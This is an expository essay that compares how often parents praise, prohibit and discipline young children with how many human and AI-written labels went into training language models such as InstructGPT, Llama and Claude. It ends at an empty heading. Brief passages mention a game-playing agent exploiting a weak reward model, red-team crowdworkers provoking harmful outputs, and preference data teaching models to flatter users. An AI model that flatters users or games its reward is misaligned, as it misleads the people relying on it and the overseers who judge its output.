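The rate is even higher under a wider definition. In *An Observational Study of Mothers' Commands and Their Young Children's Responses*, Bailey counted every command a mother gave, including instructions to do something. She visited 15 mothers and their firstborn children, aged about 14 months, six times each, for 40 minutes at a time. The mothers gave a command every two minutes on average, or about 30 an hour. This is nearly three times Dahl's rate, even though these children had no older siblings to quarrel with.

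A command counts as feedback if it responds to something the child did. "Bring me the ball" may not, since it tells her what to do next, and it is more like the prompt a model receives than the reward that follows. Some of Bailey's 30 commands an hour would count as interventions and many would not, so that rate is best treated as an upper limit on spoken attempts to direct a child of that age.

### Encouragement and prohibition in 42 families

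Interventions cover only the negative feedback that parents give children about their behaviour. The usual source for both positive and negative feedback is Hart and Risley's study of American families, which is also known for its estimates of how many words children hear. Observers visited each of 42 families for an hour a month, from the age of seven to nine months until the child turned three. They started that early so that the family would be used to them before the child began talking. The visits produced 1,318 hour-long observations, which took six years to transcribe, code and check before the researchers saw their first results.

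Hart and Risley's article *The Early Catastrophe* (2003), an excerpt from their 1995 book, gives hourly rates for prohibitions and for "affirmatives", or encouraging words. The researchers sorted families into three groups, mainly by occupation. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that each affirmative or prohibition was one utterance.

| | Professional (13 families) | Working-class (23 families) | On welfare (6 families) |
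|---|---|---|---|
| Parent utterances per hour | 487 | 301 | 176 |
| Affirmatives per hour | 32 | 12 | 5 |
| Prohibitions per hour | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Affirmatives and prohibitions as a share of utterances | 7.6% | 6.3% | 9.1% |

Children in professional families received 37 pieces of feedback an hour, and children in welfare families received 16. Feedback made up a roughly similar share of what parents said in all three groups, between 6 and 9%. The groups differed far more in the balance between encouragement and prohibition. About one in seven pieces of feedback was a prohibition in professional families, compared with more than two in three in welfare families. Children in welfare families received the least feedback overall but the most prohibitions, so counting only prohibitions would make it seem that they received the most feedback.

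Dahl's mothers intervened surprisingly often, at twice the rate at which Hart and Risley's professional parents prohibited, although both groups were well educated. One might expect Hart and Risley's rate to be higher, because they counted utterances, including every repeated "no", while Dahl counted situations. Dahl's rate is probably higher partly because he included physical restraint, distraction and mild suggestions, which a count of spoken prohibitions could leave out. The siblings and mealtimes in his study may also have raised it.

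The affirmatives also raise a question of definition, because an encouraging word is not always praise. Gunderson and colleagues (2013) counted praise itself in *Parent Praise to 1- to 3-Year-Olds*. They observed 53 families at home in 90-minute sessions and found that about 3% of parents' utterances were praise. If the same share held in Hart and Risley's three groups, the amount those parents talked would imply about 15, 9 and 5 instances of praise an hour.

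The estimate matches the 5 affirmatives an hour in welfare families and is fairly close to the 12 in working-class families, but it is less than half of the 32 in professional families. The professional parents may have praised unusually often, or many of their affirmatives may have been looser encouragement. Either way, 32 an hour is too high to use as a typical rate of praise, and a rate between 5 and 15 is more defensible.

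### From an hour to four years

Hart and Risley multiplied their hourly rates by 5,200 waking hours a year, which assumes a 14-hour day. They estimated that a child in a professional family receives 166,000 encouragements and 26,000 prohibitions a year, compared with 62,000 and 36,000 in a working-class family and 26,000 and 57,000 in a family on welfare. By age four, they estimated, the child in the professional family has received 560,000 more encouragements than prohibitions, while the child in the family on welfare has received 125,000 more prohibitions than encouragements.

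A waking day of 12 hours instead of 14 would reduce all of these totals by about 14%. The researchers also applied the same rate to all four years, although they observed children only between the ages of seven months and three years. Parents have little reason to prohibit anything a newborn does. If a child hears almost no prohibitions in her first year, the four-year total for prohibitions is too high by about a third.

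Hart and Risley called their figures a first approximation and argued that any error would be well under a factor of ten. This is a reasonable defence of the totals as order-of-magnitude estimates, but a weaker defence of the differences between the groups, which depend on which families took part.

The researchers first recruited friends with babies and families whose children had attended a preschool where the researchers had worked. They found the rest through birth announcements, preferring families who owned a home and had a telephone because these seemed likely to stay in the study. Only six families were on welfare, and all six were African American, as was one of the 13 professional families. Any comparison between these two groups therefore compares race and community as well as income.

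*Reexamining the Verbal Environments of Children From Different Socioeconomic Backgrounds* (Sperry, Sperry and Miller, 2019) tested the best-known result, the gap of 30 million words, through repeated home observations of 42 children aged 18 to 48 months in five American communities. Science News' *Huge ‘word gap’ holding back low-income children may not exist after all* reported that the study found virtually no class difference in the number of words a child's main caregiver addressed to the child.

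*Language Does Matter* (Sperry, Sperry and Miller, 2018), a reply to critics, reports that main caregivers in low-income African American families in the Black Belt, a region of the American South, spoke 1,838 words an hour. The rate was 616 in Hart and Risley's welfare families, who were also poor and African American, and 2,153 in their professional families. The gap between the Black Belt and professional families disappeared when Sperry and colleagues added speech from other relatives and speech the child overheard.

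Golinkoff, Hoff and three other psychologists who study early language objected in *Language Matters* that the new study had no group of highly educated families comparable to Hart and Risley's professionals, so it could not show that such families talk no more than others. They added that poor families can vary widely and still differ on average from rich ones. They also argued that overheard speech does little for a child just starting to talk, because she has to stop what she is doing, attend to other people's conversation and work out what it is about.

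The study by Sperry and colleagues shows that six families in one city are a poor guide to low-income families in general. Two groups of similar income and the same race differed threefold in how much caregivers said to their children. Sperry and colleagues concede that they had no group of professional families, so their study does not show that the word gap is zero.

The dispute was about words, but this conclusion also matters for feedback. The rates of 5 affirmatives and 11 prohibitions an hour come from the same six families as the 616 words, and there is no reason to think the rates are more representative. Caregivers in the Black Belt, who talked three times as much, may well have encouraged their children more often too.

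The pattern of prohibition has some independent support, however. Minton and colleagues found that mothers who had not attended college were markedly more prohibitive and intrusive than those who had. Every family in their sample was white, so race cannot explain that difference. Mothers were also more intrusive with sons than with daughters. Prohibition probably varied with parents' education, at least in the United States in those decades, but the factor of two in Hart and Risley's table is much less certain.

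The disagreement about overheard speech also applies to discipline. When a mother tells an older brother to stop throwing food, the toddler beside him hears a prohibition that a study of interventions directed at her would not count. Golinkoff and colleagues would presumably doubt that she learns much from it, since it takes the same effort to follow as any other overheard remark. But a scolding at the table is loud and has a visible cause, so it is easier to follow than most adult conversation. Families with several children may therefore provide many more examples of feedback than any single child receives directly.

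### What parents report and what recorders catch

Asking parents how often they discipline their children is much cheaper than observing them, but the answers can be badly wrong. The clearest evidence concerns spanking. Holden, Williamson and Holland (2014) had parents in 33 families, mostly mothers, wear audio recorders at home for four to six evenings. The children averaged just under four years old. According to *Real-time audio of corporal punishment shows kids misbehave within 10 minutes*, an announcement from the researchers' university, SMU, the recorders captured 41 occasions on which a parent hit or spanked a child.

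The figure that made the news was 18 spankings a week, compared with the 18 a year that parents of two-year-olds typically report in surveys. The university's announcement gives the weekly figure as an average and does not restrict it to any group of families. In *Parents Who Support Corporal Punishment Do It a Lot*, a report for *Scientific American*, Nicholson explains more precisely that it was the median among mothers who spanked, so it excludes families in which nobody hit a child.

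The rate of 18 incidents a week cannot describe the whole sample. It works out to about 2.6 a day, or just over ten in four evenings. With 41 incidents altogether, no more than three families could have reached that rate during the recordings. The weekly rate therefore probably comes from scaling up a few recorded hours to all the time a child is awake. If parents are more irritable while cooking supper and bathing children than at other times of day, the estimate is too high.

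A more cautious comparison uses all 33 families. They wore the recorders on 132 to 198 evenings in total, which gives one incident every three to five evenings. Over a year that would be roughly 75 to 115 incidents per family, even if no parent hit a child outside the recorded hours. This is still four to six times the number parents report. The ages differ, and 33 volunteer families are not a national sample, but a gap that large is hard to explain unless parents leave out many incidents. The fiftyfold gap implied by the headline is much less secure.

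Parents' descriptions of how they spank were also inaccurate. Those who approve of spanking tend to say that they do it calmly, for serious misbehaviour and as a last resort. On the recordings, parents sounded angry beforehand in 49% of incidents, and on average less than 30 seconds passed between the first non-violent attempt at discipline and the blow. The offences included sucking fingers and getting out of a chair. In 30 of the 41 incidents the child misbehaved again within ten minutes, so a strong signal does not guarantee that the child will act on it. This does not show that spanking caused the misbehaviour or that a reprimand would have worked better.

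One mother hit her child 11 times in a row, which counts as one human judgment but 11 signals received by the child. On a questionnaire, a parent would presumably report this as one spanking or leave it out.

Spanking is an extreme case because parents have an obvious motive to under-report it. They are unlikely to be ashamed of ordinary interventions, such as telling a toddler to leave the cat's food alone, but these are harder to remember because there are so many of them. A mother who intervenes ten times an hour will not remember the day's total at bedtime, but she is likely to remember the few occasions that upset her or the child.

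Asking mothers what they care about is not a substitute for counting how often they intervene. Dahl asked mothers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 4, how important it was to ask their child not to do certain things. They gave harm to others an average of 3.76, dangerous behaviour 3.59 and inconvenient behaviour 2.82. Ranked by how often the mothers intervened, the order was reversed. A survey asking these mothers what they taught their children would have put harming others first, though it accounted for about one intervention in sixteen.

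The ratings are still useful because they help explain why mothers insisted more firmly in the rarer cases. The phone interviews in the same study relied on parents' accounts of particular events soon after they happened. Parents can be good at giving such accounts, but they are much less reliable at estimating totals.

### What an observer misses

Even a perfect record of what parents do and say would omit some of what a child learns about her behaviour. A raised eyebrow can stop a toddler as effectively as a "no", but an audio recorder misses it, and a camera that follows the child may not show the mother's face. Audio does preserve tone of voice, which can make the same words a joke or a threat. Holden's team could tell from tone that parents were angry, but a table of prohibitions per hour omits tone.

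A child who falls off the sofa gets feedback about climbing on it, whether or not anyone comments. Dahl points out that hitting someone is different, because it hurts the victim and not the child who does it. To learn about hitting, the child depends on other people's reactions, including the victim's. Siblings were the most common victims in his study, and a brother who screams or hits back gives immediate and forceful feedback, but the observers recorded only what mothers did.

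Home observations also leave out feedback from other adults, such as day-care staff, grandparents and, for older children, teachers. About 60% of the mothers in Holden's study worked outside the home, so someone else was presumably prohibiting and praising their children during the day. Multiplying a parent's hourly rate by all of a child's waking hours assumes that these people give feedback as often as the parent does. A day-care worker looking after a dozen children probably directs fewer remarks at each one, though every child in the room can hear the remarks directed at the others.

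The hourly rates also come from American families. Dahl explicitly limited his hypothesis about firmness to middle-class families in the United States, and the rates of encouragement would be unrealistic in some other places. Hart and Risley's professional parents gave 32 affirmatives an hour, but adults speak to a young Tsimane child for a minute or less per hour. To match the American rate in that time, they would have to say an affirmative about every two seconds and nothing else. Prohibition depends less on how much adults talk, because it needs few words or none, as when an adult takes a knife from a child without speaking.

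All-day recordings could in principle extend the counts to more families and countries, but someone would still have to listen to them to find the prohibitions and praise.

Finally, the parents in these studies knew they were being studied. To reduce the effect of this, Hart and Risley visited for months before the children could talk, and Dahl asked mothers to behave as if nobody were there. Most parents under observation probably try to be a little more patient and encouraging than usual, which would make the counts of praise too high and those of harsh discipline too low. The counts of ordinary prohibitions could be too high or too low, since a mother with a visitor may intervene sooner to show she is paying attention or may let small things pass to avoid a scene.

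## Records of human demonstrations and comparisons in post-training

Counting how often parents say no requires watching families at home. Developers of language models know how many human labels they bought, but they publish the totals only when they choose to. The most detailed counts come from papers published from 2017 to 2024, and the models they describe are no longer current. Over those years, the largest reported figure rose from a few thousand comparisons to more than ten million human-annotated examples.

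### From game clips to summaries

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A person watched two clips of one or two seconds each and chose the better one, and a reward model fitted to these choices supplied the rewards. The programs had no access to the score. The researchers used 700 comparisons for a robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game. They also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. OpenAI later applied the same approach to language models.

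The method was meant to save human effort. The programs needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too much for anyone to watch, and people judged less than 1% of it. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, so no task needed more than about five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. So from the start, the method gave the programs far more rewards than people had to supply.

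The timing of the comparisons mattered. When the researchers used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had been trained on too little of the program's later behaviour to evaluate it well. Developers of language models have since tended to collect comparisons in rounds, using answers from the latest version of the model.

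Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons between summaries. Comparing summaries is slower than comparing clips, because the labeler also has to read the post. The work took thousands of hours, and even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes per comparison. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose at random.

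Before any of this, OpenAI had trained the models to imitate about 117,000 summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. These count as demonstrations, although nobody wrote them to teach a model. A count of the labels OpenAI paid for would leave them out.

### InstructGPT's rankings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives unusually full figures for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors did the labelling, and the prompts came from them and from OpenAI's customers.

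| Stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Total | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | An answer |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | An order of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The demonstrations were mostly short. On the contractors' own prompts, half of the answers were 18 tokens or fewer. The 12,725 demonstrations also covered fewer than 12,725 kinds of request, because some shared an instruction. A contractor could write one instruction, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet", with several tweets and their correct labels. The researchers then made several training items from it, each with a different tweet as the question and the rest as examples. The model later used for reinforcement learning was trained on the set twice, so it received about 25,000 demonstrations,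 counting repeats.

The number of comparisons is harder to determine because the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, instead of choosing between two. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 rankings therefore contain between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the researchers dropped.

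These pairs are not independent judgments. If a contractor ranks A above B and B above C, the ranking of A above C adds no information. Four answers can be ordered in 24 ways, so ranking them gives at most as much information as 4.6 independent yes-or-no judgments (the base-2 logarithm of 24). For nine answers the figure is 18.5, about half the number of pairs. The errors are also correlated. A contractor who misreads a prompt may get most of its 36 pairs wrong, whereas 36 people judging one pair each would be unlikely to misread it in the same way.

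Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem in training. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it learned the particular answers in its data at the expense of judging new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a ranking together and averaging the penalty over them:

penalty for one ranking = −(sum of ln P(the contractor's choice) over all pairs) / (K(K − 1)/2)

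P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model gives to the contractor's choice. Because of the division, a ranking of nine answers counts about as much as a ranking of four. Training therefore treats a ranking as one unit, which is a good reason to count 33,207 human judgments. Counting the extra detail in a ranking could justify 150,000 to 610,000 yes-or-no answers, but counting all 1.2 million pairs would be too generous.

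In reinforcement learning, the model produced 256,000 rollouts on about 31,000 prompts, roughly eight answers per prompt and nearly eight rewards for every human ranking. Even at this stage, most of what the model trained on was ordinary pre-training text, not feedback. The researchers mixed in about two million pieces of this text, eight times the number of rollouts, because the model otherwise got worse at some standard language tests.

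This amount of feedback had a large effect. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

### Hundreds of thousands of comparisons

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic relied on comparisons and used no human-written demonstrations for fine-tuning in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. The three batches of data contain about 162,000 comparisons. A conversation typically produced about four, so there were roughly 40,000 conversations. The workers made more comparisons than the data contain, because the researchers dropped those in which the worker expressed only the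 weakest preference.

A large set of comparisons can come mostly from a few people. Early in the project, about 20 crowdworkers produced some 80% of the data. The workers also may not have shared the developers' standards. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, not far above chance. Bai and colleagues had let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety would make up for the lack of checking.

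Meta collected nearly nine times as many comparisons for its chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 of them, gathered in weekly batches, and 27,540 demonstrations. Meta chose to use few demonstrations because its researchers found that the model did better with a smaller number of good ones than with the millions of examples available from outside datasets. They also examined 180 examples and found that the model's own answers were often as good as those the annotators had written, which suggested that the annotators' time was better spent on comparisons.

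*Llama 2* also lists the sizes of older public datasets, including two discussed earlier. It counts about 166,000 comparisons in Anthropic's data, close to the 162,000 from Bai and colleagues' rounded batch sizes. For OpenAI's summaries it lists 176,625 comparisons, nearly three times Stiennon and colleagues' figure. The public release also includes comparisons that labelers made for evaluation, which probably explains the difference.

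Some of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons were much more informative than others. Annotators recorded how strongly they preferred their choice. On new safety comparisons, the safety reward model agreed with annotators 94% of the time when they called one answer "significantly better", but only 55% of the time when they called the difference negligible or were unsure. Either the labels in the second group were close to random or they depended on details the reward model could not pick up. Meta gave stronger preferences more influence in training, which a count of comparisons does not show.

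### Ten million examples, or twenty thousand

The largest public figure is for Llama 3. According to its model card, a short public description of the model, Meta fine-tuned it on public instruction datasets and "over 10M human-annotated examples". It is unclear what Meta counted as an example. In the statistics for Llama 2, each comparison contained two examples, one for each answer. By that definition, ten million examples would be five million comparisons. Meta may instead have counted each comparison once and included demonstrations and corrected answers in the total.

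*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the process in more detail but gives only percentages for the comparisons. General English made up 82%, while coding, other languages, and a combined category for reasoning and software tools made up 5 to 7% each. Meta ran six rounds of data collection and training. Annotators compared two answers and sometimes edited the better one, which produced a ranking of three. Meta trained only on comparisons where the annotator rated the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better", so it collected more human judgments than the model learned from.

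Models generated most of Llama 3's post-training data. For a typical prompt from the annotators, the latest version of the model generated between 10 and 30 answers, the reward model selected the best, and that answer became a demonstration. Counting it as a human demonstration would be misleading because no person wrote it, but people did supply the prompt and make the comparisons used to train the reward model.

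At the other extreme, the chip maker Nvidia reportedly used only about 20,000 human-annotated items to post-train Nemotron-4 340B, released in the same year. That is one five-hundredth of Meta's figure. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how Nvidia generated synthetic data in place of more human work. The difference in human influence is smaller than the difference between the two totals, because when one model writes or judges training data for another, any human labels that shaped the first model also affect the second but are not included in its count.

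### How much of it concerned conduct

Parents' interventions are all about behaviour, but most human labels for language models are about whether an answer is useful. The comparisons used for robots and games were not about harm. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers judged how faithfully a summary conveyed the post, so an invented detail would count against it, but they did not compare summaries specifically for honesty.

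For InstructGPT, contractors marked 6.9% of the ranking prompts and 0.9% of the demonstration prompts as containing sensitive content. They did not check every prompt, but if the shares hold for the rest, about 2,300 rankings and 115 demonstrations were on sensitive subjects. Requests for a moral judgment made up 1.1% of the ranking prompts and 0.3% of the demonstration prompts.

Even these figures overstate the amount of training in conduct, because the contractors labelling the training data were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Truthfulness and harmlessness came first only in the final evaluation. The labelling screen also asked whether each answer gave harmful advice or insulted a protected group, but the reward model was trained only on the rankings. Bai and colleagues therefore say that InstructGPT was not trained for harmlessness.

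The 6.9% happens to be close to the 6.4% of interventions that concerned harm to others in the homes Dahl observed. The mothers were firmest in those cases, whereas OpenAI's contractors were supposed to favour the more helpful answer.

Anthropic collected separate comparisons for harmlessness, about 44,000 of the 162,000. Nearly all of them came early:

| Batch | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmlessness share |
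|---|---|---|---|
| First models | 44,000 | 42,000 | 49% |
| Models that chose the best of several answers | 52,000 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Models updated roughly weekly | 22,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 | 27% |

For the comparisons of harm, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then chose the *more harmful* of its two responses, so the conversation got steadily worse. This was a good way to find faults, but the better response in a pair might only be less bad. Bai and colleagues concluded that the method was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour and advised others to have workers choose the better response. A child who hears only "no" has a similar problem, since she learns what to avoid but not what to do instead.

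The researchers treated honesty as part of helpfulness. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts, and workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Workers therefore probably preferred convincing falsehoods in some of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. Anthropic soon relied less on people to judge harm, and for the main models in *Constitutional AI* (2022), it used human labels only for helpfulness.

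Meta also treated helpfulness and safety separately, but the main text of *Llama 2* does not divide the 1.4 million comparisons between them. In one experiment, Meta combined about 900,000 helpfulness samples with about 100,000 safety samples. If the comparisons were split in the same proportions, about 140,000 were about safety, three times as many as Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons but a much smaller share of the total. This is a rough guess, because the experiment's figures are not counts of comparisons. Meta also collected a few thousand demonstrations of safe answers, then stopped because the model quickly learned to write safe answers that were often more detailed than the annotators' own.

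In 47% of the safety comparisons both answers were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe, so the annotator chose a safe answer over an unsafe one in only 18%. The model could still learn from the other comparisons, such as how to refuse politely or which of two bad answers does less damage. But they did not show it the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, which a parent's prohibition usually shows a child.

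Llama 3's published breakdown of comparisons has no category for safety. Meta says it combined human data from outside suppliers with synthetic data to reduce safety risks in the next version, Llama 3.1. The number of human-annotated examples is therefore a poor guide to how many people's judgments of right and wrong went into these models.

### What companies withhold

Public records are much less complete for current models. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the exact balance of human and AI-written preference labels in the latest models. He says that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names Nvidia's HelpSteer series, including *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. These datasets don't indicate how many labels the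 leading companies use privately.

Llama 3's model card gives a total of ten million examples but no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many were comparisons or how many concerned harm. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses how open AI models are, criticises the card for giving no detail on training data.

Some of the secrecy comes from the way companies buy labels. Lambert reports that suppliers' standard contracts often forbid customers to release the data. A small contract might cost around $500,000 for weekly batches over six weeks, and larger ones cost millions. A developer with competitors also has little reason to disclose what it bought.

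A company can also buy many more labels than its final model learns from. Lambert says that early batches often contain more data that must be thrown out, and that companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model. Bai and colleagues' exclusion of weak preferences and Meta's selection for Llama 3 are published examples of smaller losses. Companies that disclose a total should therefore say whether it counts labels collected or labels used.

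Human work has also shifted towards tasks that a count of demonstrations and comparisons leaves out. Lambert says that, apart from preference data, human effort now goes mainly into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. Someone who writes a difficult problem influences the model by choosing what it practises, but does not judge its behaviour. Similarly, a parent who takes a child to the playground decides what the child will practise, but an observer counting prohibitions and praise would not record that.

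### Ratings from ordinary users

Users judge a model's answers too, not just paid annotators. Many chatbots have buttons for marking a response as good or bad, and some occasionally show two responses for the user to choose between. The buttons produce ratings of single responses rather than comparisons, but a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization can train a model on these ratings without pairing them.

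Companies may use these ratings to train new models or only to measure existing ones, and Lambert says this varies between applications. He gives no totals, but the number of ratings could easily exceed any of the counts for paid labels. If a chatbot had 50 million users a day and one in a thousand rated one answer, the developer would collect 50,000 ratings a day and pass Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons in less than a month. Whether this happens in practice is guesswork, but the published counts of paid labels may cover only a small part of the human feedback that some models receive.

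The best public counts of comparisons come from older websites where users vote on one another's writing. *Llama 2* lists 1,038,480 comparisons from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and 74,882 from a Stanford collection based on Reddit. The preferences in both datasets are inferred from users' votes. Meta trained its helpfulness reward model on its own comparisons and a sample of the public datasets. The voters were judging other people's answers, usually years before the model existed, so their votes are more like praise a child overhears than a response to the child.

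OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts for which InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers, and all the prompts used for reinforcement learning. Meta says it used none of its users' data to fine-tune Llama 3.

User ratings are also a doubtful way to teach a model how to behave. Users rate whether an answer satisfied them, so someone who wanted help with a fraud may well give a polite refusal a thumbs-down. Lambert warns that human preference data can teach models to flatter people and agree with their beliefs at the expense of the truth. Paid annotators have this weakness too, but a developer can give them written rules about harm and check whether they follow them.

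## Records of labels written by AI models

Anthropic used 182,831 AI-written comparisons for *Constitutional AI* in 2022. By 2025 a public collection held 40 million preference pairs, and people had labelled only a small part of them. Labels written by AI models increase the number of feedback signals delivered in training, but not the number of human judgments.

### How a model makes a comparison

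The method in *Constitutional AI* is still a good guide to how AI models label answers. A language model writes two answers to a prompt that invites bad behaviour, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then give another model, the judge, a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, a written principle, and the two answers marked A and B. Under one principle, the judge should choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A few solved examples before the question show the judge the format.

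The researchers read off the probabilities that the judge gives to A and B as its next token and rescale them to add up to 1. If A gets 70%, that figure becomes the label, and the reward model's penalty for the comparison is

penalty = −[0.7 × ln P(A is better) + 0.3 × ln P(B is better)]

The penalty is lowest when the reward model also gives A 70%, which in the Bradley-Terry formula means scoring A above B by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. When the label is a person's plain choice of A, the penalty keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. Anthropic got much better results with these graded labels than with labels rounded to a plain A or B. The researchers suspected the reason was that the judge's probabilities were fairly accurate.

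The researchers also tried having the judge reason in writing before answering. The judge usually picked a winner in its reasoning, so its probabilities came out close to 0 or 100%. They confined the probabilities to between 40 and 60%, which caps the score difference implied by any one label at about 0.41. Without this limit, the trained model learned to give more extreme responses. Training then continues as it does with human comparisons.

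Some newer work replaces the general principle with a rubric, a set of criteria for one prompt. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to write a rubric for every example in a set of human preferences. The rubrics averaged 2,062 characters, nearly eight times the length of the reasons that came with the original preferences.

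### Sixteen principles and 183,000 comparisons

Anthropic's AI judge compared one pair of answers for each of 182,831 prompts. That is about four times the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons that crowdworkers had made for the company's earlier assistant. Anthropic mixed the AI labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so the judge supplied 57% of the combined comparisons.

People contributed little to the part about harm. They wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model wrote the other 140,335. The researchers wrote 16 principles for the comparisons, in what they describe as an ad hoc way, and drew one at random for each label, so each principle was used for about 11,400 comparisons. The principle quoted above is 23 words long in full. If the others are of similar length, the whole list is under 400 words.

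What the judge model had already learned about harm probably mattered more than the exact list of principles. The evidence comes from an earlier stage of the project, in which a model criticised and rewrote its own answers four times per prompt, using 16 similar principles. The number of principles made no significant difference to how harmless the rewritten answers scored, though the researchers expected a longer list to make the answers more varied.

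Crowdworkers who talked with the finished models judged those trained on AI labels more harmless than those trained on human harmlessness labels. But the test somewhat favoured the AI labels, because Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to mark down evasive answers, whereas the older human labels came from workers who had often rewarded evasion.

With AI labels, a developer can change its standard by rewriting a principle and running the judge again, instead of commissioning tens of thousands of new human comparisons. Anthropic did this when its models became too harsh with people who made harmful requests. It reworded some principles to discourage accusatory answers, and the models' behaviour seemed to improve.

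### Open recipes

Lambert says many new teams use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead of human preference data because human data is so hard to collect. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, made this much easier. It contains about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, all rated by GPT-4. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a successor, uses the same kind of rating, in which a judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions.

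Lambert explains that developers turn UltraFeedback's ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. The size of the dataset depends on whether one counts scores or comparisons. With four scores for each of four answers per prompt, it has about a million scores. Pairing every answer to a prompt with every other would give up to 384,000 comparisons, but the usual method gives at most 64,000.

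Models can learn from these labels. In the *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiments, training on the original UltraFeedback pairs raised a reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a test of picking the best answer, from 29% to about 58%. Training a language model directly on the same pairs raised its average score on four tests from 51% to 54%.

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, used a version of the UltraFeedback pipeline for *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training recipe. For *Olmo 3* (2025), it changed the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and added pairs that need no judge. In these pairs, a model with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion answer the same prompt, and the larger model's answer automatically counts as better. These labels all depend on one human decision, to assume that the larger model usually answers better.

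The benefit of such pairs can be small. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested many pairings of stronger and weaker models. On average, a pairing raised a small Qwen model's mean benchmark score by about half a point, from 40.2%, and Mistral 7B's by 0.14 of a point. A large set may also contain many pairs that add little. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), the 5,000 pairs with the largest quality differences worked about as well as all 16,500.

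### Forty million pairs

The largest of these collections comes from the company Skywork AI. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and kept 26 million to train reward models.

The researchers began with about a million pairs, which they processed in eight rounds. People labelled some, and language models labelled others after seeing similar pairs that people had already judged. In each round, the researchers looked for new pairs resembling those their reward model got wrong and had the language models label these next. They then sorted tens of millions of pairs without further human work. They normally kept a pair if the reward model agreed with its existing label, and otherwise let the language models decide.

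Liu and colleagues also measured how much each kind of labelling improved the reward model's average score on several tests. Adding 12 million unsorted pairs to their small starting set brought no improvement. In a separate experiment on the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and filtering them with human annotators raised it by 2.3 points.

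Human labels were only slightly better than AI labels when annotators worked unaided, and the best human labels depended on help from AI. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 of a point. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points when they could consult search engines and other AI models as well. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had judged also improved the AI labels, adding 0.9 of a point.

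Some of the 14 million rejected pairs were labeled backward. Liu and colleagues reversed these labels and added the pairs back, which raised their best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. A simple count of the original 40 million pairs would have included these backward labels as feedback.

### Anthropic's current constitution

Leading companies do not publish comparable totals, but Anthropic has described some of its methods. Its earlier constitution for Claude was a list of separate principles, while the new one, published in January 2026, explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, in the hope that models will apply them sensibly in unfamiliar situations. Claude uses this document to write several kinds of training data, including conversations, example responses and rankings of possible responses. The 2022 approach of using AI-written comparisons therefore continues,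 in the form of these rankings, as one part of a larger process.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic also trains Claude on AI-written documents about the constitution, on stories about AI systems that behave well, and on example answers to difficult ethical questions. A count of comparisons would not include any of these.

People still make some of the comparisons. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who select preferences, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. It does not give the number of human or AI labels, so outsiders cannot tell whether current Claude models learn from more or fewer AI-written comparisons than the 183,000 of 2022.

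### How often AI judges agree with people

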